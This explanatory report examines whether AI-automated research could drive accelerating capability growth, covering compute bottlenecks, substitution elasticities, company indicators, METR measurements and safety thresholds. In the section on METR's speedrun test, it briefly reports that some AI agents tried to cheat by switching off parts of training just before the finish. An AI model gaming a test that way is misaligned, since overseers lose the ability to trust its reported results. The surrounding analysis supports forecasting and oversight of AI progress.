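Physicists call an infinity that comes from the choice of measure a coordinate singularity. The first mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained one at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that it disappears in a different system of coordinates. Ord applies this idea to AI. His main example is the average time between mistakes, which can become infinite while the share of correct answers only reaches 100 per cent. He describes METR's time horizon as a somewhat similar measure.

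Suppose a model's chance of failure is the same in every hour of a task. If it completes one-hour tasks 90 per cent of the time, its success rate on an L-hour task is 0.9^L, which falls to one half at 6.6 hours.

| Success on one-hour tasks | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 99% | 69 hours |
| 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 100% | infinite |

Between the last two rows, the success rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point and the horizon becomes infinite. Another system might still solve much harder problems than one with an infinite horizon, or solve the same problems with far less compute. METR could not observe an infinite horizon, because its longest tasks take people about 16 hours.

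Efficiency measures have a similar problem. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Even with unlimited effective compute, a system might do poorly on tasks that lack such a check. In that case, a singularity in effective compute would leave some abilities below human level.

Switching to a logarithmic scale can change whether growth counts as super-exponential, but it does not remove a singularity. When f = A log A, for example, capability A grows super-exponentially, while log A grows only exponentially. Two forecasters using these scales could disagree about whether growth is super-exponential while agreeing that it never becomes singular.

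## Bottlenecks that stop an acceleration early

Each cycle of a research loop can bring a smaller improvement than the last, even if the cycles keep getting shorter, because AI labour may become plentiful while chips, data or human judgement stay scarce. To predict how long an acceleration would last, a forecaster has to know which input will run short first and how well the others can replace it.

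### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for a lack of the other, and complements if neither achieves much alone. In AI research, the most disputed pair is labour (human or artificial) and experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas.

Economists describe such pairs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When the price of labour rises by 1 per cent relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ per cent more compute per worker. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With equal weights, the function is

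effort = (0.5 × labour^ρ + 0.5 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

effort = 1/(0.5/labour + 0.5/compute).

If labour and compute both start at 1, research effort is also 1. With compute held at 1, ten times the labour raises effort to 1.82. With unlimited labour the first term vanishes, leaving 1/0.5 = 2, so adding AI researchers could at most double research effort. The table shows how much this result depends on σ, again with compute held at 1.

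| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 15 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates for labour and capital in other industries correspond to a maximum speed-up in progress of between about 2 and 100 times. Progress would slow after reaching that ceiling, because the same effort achieves less as ideas get harder to find.

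The ceiling also depends on how scarce compute is at the start. At σ = 0.5, unlimited labour would raise effort tenfold if compute had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and training compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they measured how much compute per employee rose in response.

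The first specification uses labour and raw compute as the two inputs and gives σ = 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

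The answers differ because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions. A unit of calculation became cheaper and took up a growing share of budgets, as it would if companies were replacing labour with compute. A frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew so quickly. Its share of budgets rose despite the higher price, so companies probably cannot replace these experiments with labour.

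Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance and partly accounts for the second result. The first result depends on how they calculate compute prices, and an alternative method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so the formula above gives a ceiling of roughly 300-fold, whereas 2.58 gives no ceiling.

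Even σ = 1 may not be enough for an acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, considers a case where compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort. Doubling labour then raises effort by only 26 per cent. This cuts the returns to adding AI researchers by roughly a factor of three, to below the value of 1 that a fully automated loop needs to accelerate.

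### Why compute might not bind

Forethought doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital typically varied about twofold in those data, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of having smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one. If that guess is right, a ceiling of 2 on the speed-up is too low.

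Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so when efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, and that their number does not rise. Forethought replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against σ near zero, but it does not rule out milder complementarity, because companies were also hiring many more researchers.

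The amount of testing that thinking can replace depends on how the values of different ideas are related. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares one extreme, where the value of every idea is an independent random draw, with another, where good ideas follow patterns. In the first case, only a test can reveal an idea's value, so intelligence does not help. In the second, an AI system that learns the patterns can skip many tests.

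Forethought's best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore hardly matter until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, 10,000 times the labour raises effort only 15-fold at a σ of 0.83 and 100-fold at a σ of 1, which suggests that compute would matter sooner. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

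### Tasks that still need people

Human labour can also be a bottleneck while AI can do only part of the research. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a similar model to AI research, treating the tasks as complements with σ = 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output to about six times what the human researchers would produce alone. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370 times. But AI labour is limited by the fixed stock of chips it runs on. Automating more tasks spreads those chips more thinly unless each unit of compute also does more research.

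AI therefore has to improve fast enough in both the share of tasks it can do (capability) and its research output per unit of compute (efficiency). Each has its own measure of returns, and acceleration sustains itself only if both measures exceed 1.

| | Central estimate of returns | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When Tadepalli drew values at random from the range for each input, 49 per cent of the draws led to self-sustaining acceleration. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the draws. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none led to acceleration, compared with 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out experimental and training compute, so 49 per cent is probably too high if either is a serious bottleneck.

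### Algorithms that need more training compute

Estimates of efficiency progress usually assume that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found a roughly 20,000-fold gain in training efficiency over about a decade, with about a fifth of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, coming from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

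In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for gains in algorithmic efficiency by training small models with and without particular innovations. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Including published estimates for other innovations brought the total reduction to less than a factor of 100.

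They found much of the missing gain when they compared designs at several scales. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies the gain by 3.7, and changes that help equally at every scale multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,400. The transformer and the better balance, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of this total when measured in logarithms.

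The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and small errors in the slopes would change the total considerably. If the extrapolation is roughly right, much of the apparent algorithmic progress depended on compute continuing to grow.

That would weaken the research loop on fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues take a rate of 1.5-fold a year at small scale from this work, but their own calibration uses threefold. Substituting 1.5 for 3, which they do not do, lowers the returns to research from 1 to about 0.37 and the strength of the loop from 0.56 to about 0.21.

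They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of algorithms and T training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then doubles to 200, C jumps to 40,000, because the better algorithms can finally contribute. A burst of automated research on fixed chips would in this case build up an overhang of algorithms that are waiting for compute.

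Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were scaling up, and that with fixed compute they would look for different ones. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, gives this some support. Between May 2024 and early 2026, participants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, a 32-fold gain without a larger model. Part of that gain came from faster software and from importing known techniques, so researchers probably could not repeat it indefinitely.

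Scale dependence also makes it less likely that small experiments can replace large ones. An innovation that helps a lot at frontier scale may show little benefit in a small test, so researchers short of compute might discard it.

### Growth spurts and low ceilings

AI may also speed up work on only some parts of a system. Suppose that training requires two processes whose compute costs add up, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. Overall efficiency A then follows

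1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, A is 1. If AI improves only the second process, A rises to 1.33 when A₂ reaches 4 and to 1.82 when it reaches 20, but it can never exceed 2. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in A₂ raises A by 0.5 per cent, but once A₂ has quadrupled, the same improvement raises A by only 0.2 per cent. This weakens the feedback loop, so the acceleration is temporary.

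The processes that AI cannot improve limit the total gain, and their share of the cost determines the limit. If they make up 10 per cent of the cost, the gain cannot exceed tenfold until somebody improves them.

A single component may also have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level program that carries out calculations on a chip. A kernel that runs at 50 per cent efficiency can improve at most twofold, however good the AI that rewrites it. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot.

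### Easy improvements run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples faster and more cheaply than people but cannot reach the top of the tree. Let λ be the share of possible improvements within the agents' reach. The share that remains unfound is

λ × exp(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × exp(−r_H x_H),

where x_H and x_A are spending on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find improvements. More spending on agents shrinks only the first term.

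If λ is 0.4, so that agents can find only 40 per cent of the possible improvements, and none have been found yet, even unlimited agents leave 60 per cent unfound. People then find the same fraction of the remaining improvements each year as they did before. Each generation of agents therefore produces a jump, and a stronger generation that can find half of the improvements produces another. Frequent releases could make a series of such jumps look smooth. The acceleration would sustain itself only if each doubling of the agents' time horizon led to more than one doubling in the next generation, which depends on how many improvements are just beyond what the current agents can find.

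Some evidence is consistent with this. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by around 11 per cent. In the nanoGPT speedrun, two contributions by AI systems saved about 1 per cent each, while a new training method devised by people saved 21 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on the same task in which agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

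These results come from models available in the first half of 2026. They show that those agents soon ran out of improvements they could find, but not how much further later models can get. Most of the tasks also involved optimising existing programs, so they do not test whether AI can find a new research direction that opens up more easy improvements.

### Data and skills that are hard to check

Training also needs data, which more research cannot always supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, part of that progress cannot be repeated, because developers can filter their existing text only so many times. Data for later training stages may be easier to expand, since AI can help build automatically scored practice tasks. As a reason for optimism, Cunningham and colleagues also note that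 most algorithmic progress seems to let models learn more from the same data.

Automatic scoring works best for skills where a program can check the answer, such as coding and parts of mathematics. AI research includes many such tasks. An agent can test a new prompt or scaffold with little compute, but testing whether a change to pretraining works at scale may take a long run and a lot of compute. An acceleration may therefore begin in the narrow capabilities that AI research needs without reaching broader ones.

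Cunningham and colleagues express this by adding a term to the feedback condition. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

strength of the research loop + s > 1,

where the strength includes the direct effect of past progress. The term s measures how the benefit of algorithmic efficiency to broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. Suppose the strength is 1.2, so algorithms improve faster and faster. If every 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes the next one 0.3 per cent less useful for broad work, s is −0.3. The sum is 0.9, and growth in broad capabilities slows down.

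A system that is good only at optimising algorithms might close the gap by discovering a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with skills that are hard to check. A narrow acceleration could also be dangerous by itself, because it could include finding weaknesses in software, a task whose results a program can often verify.

### The argument from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find, so an AI system that improves itself would need more and more effort for each further gain. In the standard example, keeping the density of computer chips doubling at the same pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Tadepalli notes that AI research has also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

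The strongest reply is that Eth and Davidson of Forethought already include this difficulty in their estimates of the returns to research. If those returns exceed 1, an AI workforce that grows with software quality can outpace the difficulty.

Even the chip example fits this reply. Over those four decades, chip density doubled roughly 20 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, the number of researchers would have grown much faster than was needed to keep up that pace.

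Diminishing returns alone therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration. But the reply assumes that AI labour can replace everything that drove past progress, including more chips for experiments. If it cannot, the effective workforce grows more slowly than the number of AI researchers, and rising difficulty may outpace that growth. So Thorstad's objection is much stronger when combined with a compute bottleneck.

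### Measuring a bottleneck before it binds

A forecaster can look for each bottleneck separately. Some are visible in advance, while others appear only once AI has become more capable.

| Bottleneck | Measurement that would show it | Can it be known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute | Teams given much more AI labour but no more chips make little extra progress | Yes, but only over the range tested |
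| Tasks that need people | Projects spend a growing share of their time waiting for human work | Partly, from a list of tasks AI cannot yet do |
| Training compute | New algorithms help at large scale but not at a fixed smaller one | Yes, for existing algorithms |
| A component AI cannot improve | Its share of total cost rises | Yes, from current costs |
| A low ceiling | Performance approaches a calculated maximum | Yes, where theory supplies a maximum |
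| Few easy improvements left | A second run of an agent adds much less than the first | For current agents, not for later ones |
| Data | Extra compute helps much less than extra data | Partly, from trials with less data |
| Skills that are hard to check | Progress on them lags further behind progress on checkable tasks | Only after the gap has begun to open |

To study the experimental compute bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

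Doubling labour is too small a change to settle the question, however. In the formula with equal weights, twice the labour raises effort by 33 per cent at σ = 0.5, 41 per cent at σ = 1 and 46 per cent at σ = 2. A manager could hardly tell these apart, even though effort can at most double at σ = 0.5 and has no ceiling at the other two values. With 100 times the labour, effort rises about 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold. A company could run that trial before research is fully automated by giving one team 100 times as many agents as another and the same number of chips for experiments. However, today's agents might run out of easy improvements before they ran out of compute.

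## Indicators inside AI companies

AI companies hold most of the data that would show whether a research loop is gaining strength. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and development (R&D) and its effects on progress and human oversight. Cunningham and colleagues use their feedback condition to list the data they want. The biggest gaps they want companies to fill are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how R&D spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and how much AI contributes to research, such as its share of technical advances.

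An indicator leads an acceleration if it moves before the rate of capability progress does, and lags if it moves afterwards.

| Indicator | Quantity in the theory | Leads or lags | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Automation of one research task | Leads | More code need not mean more progress |
| Share of research led by AI | Share of tasks AI can do | Leads | Small changes can push many tasks over a category boundary |
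| Surveyed uplift | Response of research effort to capability | Roughly coincides | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Uplift measured in a trial | The same | Roughly coincides, but results arrive late | The trial may cover old models or unusual tasks |
| AI's share of research compute | Weight of AI labour in research effort | Leads | Companies may spend on AI that helps little |
| Generation time | Length of the loop | Leads | Release dates differ from dates of internal use |
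| Performance on research tasks | What AI could contribute | Leads | Tests favour tasks with a clear score |
| Rate of capability progress | The acceleration itself | Lags | Added compute can cause the same rise |

Researchers disagree about whether some indicators are leading or lagging. Chan and colleagues count tests of research skills as leading indicators, because such tests show what AI could automate before a company relies on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the same tests lagging proxies for automation. Which label fits depends on the decision at stake, because a test result arrives after a company has trained the model but before it has reorganised its research around it.

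### The share of the work that AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. People probably typed less than the remaining share, because it includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's code that Anthropic could not attribute.

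A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For example, suppose engineers spend 30 per cent of their time writing code and AI does 80 per cent of that work instantly. They save 24 per cent of their time, so they can do at most 32 per cent more work.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, first published in September 2026, covers more than code and uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More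 than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 per cent for March, so nearly all of the rise happened within five months.

Part of that steepness may come from the categories. If Claude needs slightly less direction on many similar tasks, those tasks can all move from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time, even if researchers save little extra time. Strict scoring rules cause the same problem in benchmarks. The index also relies on internal records such as Slack messages, so it could change if employees change what they write down.

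The share of tasks led by AI limits the speed-up if people still have to do the rest. In Tadepalli's model of research tasks, unlimited AI labour on 26 per cent of them would raise output to about 2.2 times what the researchers could produce alone. This calculation assumes that AI-led tasks are fully automated, which they are not, and leaves out the help AI gives with the other tasks.

Anthropic has also compared the working hours of agents and people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agent hours overtook human hours in March 2026, and that by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. These hours measure running time, so they are a poor measure of useful output. Agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, and the share of sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising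 AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Both figures suggest that human attention has become a bottleneck, which would weaken the loop unless agents learn to work with less supervision.

### How much faster AI makes researchers

Surveys are the easiest way to estimate how much research effort rises when AI improves. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, which Cunningham and colleagues use in their calibration. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

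A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 shows how wrong such answers can be. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. They therefore overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's fourfold uplift were overestimated by the same factor, the true uplift would be 2.7-fold.

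The trial is poor evidence about current models because the developers used much weaker ones on code they already knew well. It is better evidence that self-reports can be too high, although nobody knows whether the error has grown or shrunk since then. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers also relied on self-reports, so its results may be too high.

A trial of this design compares AI with no AI, but the feedback condition depends on the gain from one model to the next, so even a perfect trial would not quite measure that gain. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask for a randomised trial of extra capability. A company could run one by giving a new model to a random half of its engineers a few weeks before the rest.

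Such a trial would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 15 per cent gain per ECI point that the calibration requires. This assumes that the standard deviation of engineers' output is half its average. Comparing models four points apart would take far fewer people, because the required gain is then about 75 per cent. The trial could still underestimate the gain if engineers with the new model also helped colleagues in the other group. It would also cover only the human part of research effort.

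### Compute, staff and generation time

Spending data avoid the problem of self-reports. For example, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in six months. This shows that the company found the work worth paying for, but without the starting share, outsiders cannot tell how much AI labour contributes to research.

The increase also affects the estimated returns to research, because it makes research effort grow faster. Suppose running AI models accounted for an average of 5 per cent of research spending during that half-year. The 100-fold rise would then have increased the growth of research effort from threefold to nearly fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling, the estimated returns would fall from 1 to about 0.7. A company that uses far more AI labour without making faster progress therefore has evidence against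 a strong loop, though it would have to allow time for the extra research to produce results.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking the capital share, the percentage of all AI R&D spending that goes to compute, which they consider relatively easy to report. A rising share can mean that AI is replacing people, but it can also mean that experiments have become larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. The capital share would reveal little about automation unless a company separately reported the compute used to run AI systems that do research.

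Staff numbers can also hide automation. Chan and colleagues treat a fall in the number of researchers as a sign of automation. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 9 per cent in June 2026, but the technical teams kept growing. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) notes that the company was also expanding and reorganising, so AI may not be the only cause of the fall in the junior share.

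Neither Chan and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues lists generation time as an indicator, although Ord's work shows that it determines whether growth can become singular. A company could measure it by recording when its researchers begin to use a model and when they begin to use a successor that the model helped to build. Outsiders see only release dates, which are a poor substitute because employees may use a model before its release, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. More frequent releases may also mean only that each one adds less, so the company would have to report the gain in capability per generation too.

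Competitors could learn a lot from such figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect some of them, including the capital share and how compute is divided, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

### Performance on research tasks

Tests of research skill can give earlier warning, because a model may be able to do work that nobody has yet assigned to it. With each release, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program is, so Anthropic can't necessarily train its real models 52 times as fast.

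Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The rise suggests that research judgement is improving, but 64 per cent does not mean that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

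In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was the share of a performance gap closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

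These tests reveal little about whether AI would be a cheaper way to make the same progress. METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent achieves the same improvement as people, counting the dollar cost of human labour, experiments and running the AI. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it people do.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR applied its new metric to the nanoGPT speedrun contest. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work per 1 per cent speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the hours went into ideas that failed.

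Suppose an agent achieves a total speed-up of 1.2 per cent and then makes no further progress, however much it spends. People would have to spend $3,000 to achieve the same gain, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. If human work actually cost twice as much, the horizon would be $6,000, so the result depends as much on the uncertain estimate of human cost as on the agent's performance.

METR started the agents from a highly optimised program, the record of March 2026, and allowed up to $10,000 per run. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 achieved a real speed-up of about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 one of about 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the AI ideas could in principle be used, but that most were parameter adjustments. Some agents tried to cheat, for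 example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

For comparison, METR estimated that the human work on the speedrun cost about $250,000 in total, so the agents could replace only a small part of it. METR did not test later models such as Claude Opus 5, and it measured agents working alone, whereas researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. Testing successive models on the same starting program would provide a useful leading indicator, because a horizon that rose quickly from one model to the next would mean that agents were getting past the easy improvements.

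### Separating AI's contribution from added compute

The most direct evidence so far comes from a METR study of Anthropic, conducted with access to internal data and staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

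METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with high uncertainty, and found that growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. At that share, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier value, though a doubling is within the uncertainty.

To separate the causes, a forecaster first has to subtract the effect of compute. In the rough figures from the ECI calibration, compute contributes 10 points a year and algorithmic efficiency 7. If the total pace rises 1.9-fold, from 17 to 32 points, while compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, efficiency has to contribute 22 points, which means improving about 30-fold a year instead of threefold. If compute grew 20-fold a year instead, efficiency would need to improve only sevenfold. Forecasters therefore need the figures for training compute since 2024 that Cunningham and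 colleagues request. A 30-fold improvement is so large that a forecaster should also ask whether the index exaggerates the gain.

The remaining gain in efficiency may not come from AI either. Companies have also hired more researchers and bought more chips for experiments, so isolating AI's contribution requires estimating how fast they would have progressed without it. The public cannot check much of METR's reasoning on this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

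METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees reported much higher figures, with some claiming to work up to 12 times as fast. The two results are compatible, since research also depends on compute. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, and the two are moderate substitutes (σ = 1), working 12 times as fast raises effort only 2.3-fold.

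### Thresholds for automated research

Several companies have promised extra safeguards once AI can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its highest threshold at either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress fast enough, for several months, that a generational model improvement takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes a threshold for AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, but doesn't specify how much faster.

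Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum that outsiders could audit. They base thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm. Because automated AI research could worsen many different risks, they propose instead to choose a measure of AI progress, establish its past trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They argue that such a threshold covers what all three leading companies have written.

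A threshold on the rate of progress can be used without agreement on how much AI contributes to it. A sharp rise in the rate leaves less time for safety work, whatever the cause. But a company could cross the threshold just by buying more compute, and a company whose AI was increasingly speeding up its research might stay below it if its compute growth had slowed.

The main weakness of this kind of measurement is delay. METR's study measured a speed-up that had begun around October 2025, and its work with Anthropic ended a year later. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, that year produced nearly two years' worth of progress. Regular measurement would be faster, but if the threshold were a fivefold pace sustained for six months, two and a half years' worth of progress would still take place before anyone could confirm that it had been met. With a twofold threshold, the figure would be one year's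 worth.

A company also has to decide how sure it must be that a threshold has been crossed. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would not trigger a twofold threshold if the whole range had to lie above 2, but it would if a reasonable chance of a doubling were enough. Acting on a reasonable chance gives earlier warning but also more false alarms.

Leading indicators could trigger less burdensome precautions before the rate of progress has visibly changed, such as an outside audit when AI leads a certain share of research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* objects that Chan and colleagues do not specify what value of their metrics would be too high. The feedback condition gives some thresholds, such as a 15 per cent gain in research effort per ECI point, but they are only as reliable as its calibration. The paper also mentions a proposal to make companies wait before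 using a new model for AI research. This would lengthen the feedback loop directly, so it could slow an acceleration even if nobody had measured the loop's strength correctly.

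## Detecting acceleration in capability data

Applying a threshold on the rate of progress requires finding a change of slope in a short, noisy series of scores. Outsiders mainly use two series, Epoch AI's capability scores and METR's time horizons. Both show faster progress since 2024, but the size of the speed-up depends on which models and tasks are included and which curve is fitted.

### One scale from many benchmarks

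A single benchmark can give a false impression of acceleration, because its score climbs fastest in the middle of its S-curve even if capability rises steadily. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 2, a model one unit better scores 88 per cent and a model two units better scores 98 per cent, so the second unit of progress is much harder to see.

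Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. The fit adjusts every C, D and α to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models and benchmarks link them. Adding the same number to every C and D would not change any prediction, so they anchored the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1.

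The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it does not assume any particular trend over time. It is least reliable for the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. That could also inflate its capability estimates for the newest models, which would look like an acceleration.

### How soon a doubling would show

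To test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration, Ho and colleagues simulated data containing a known one. Capability rose by about 0.55 units a year until the start of 2027 and twice as fast afterwards, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. They added random errors, gave each simulated model scores on a quarter of the benchmarks, and discarded scores close to 0 or 100 per cent. Then they estimated capability from the remaining scores alone.

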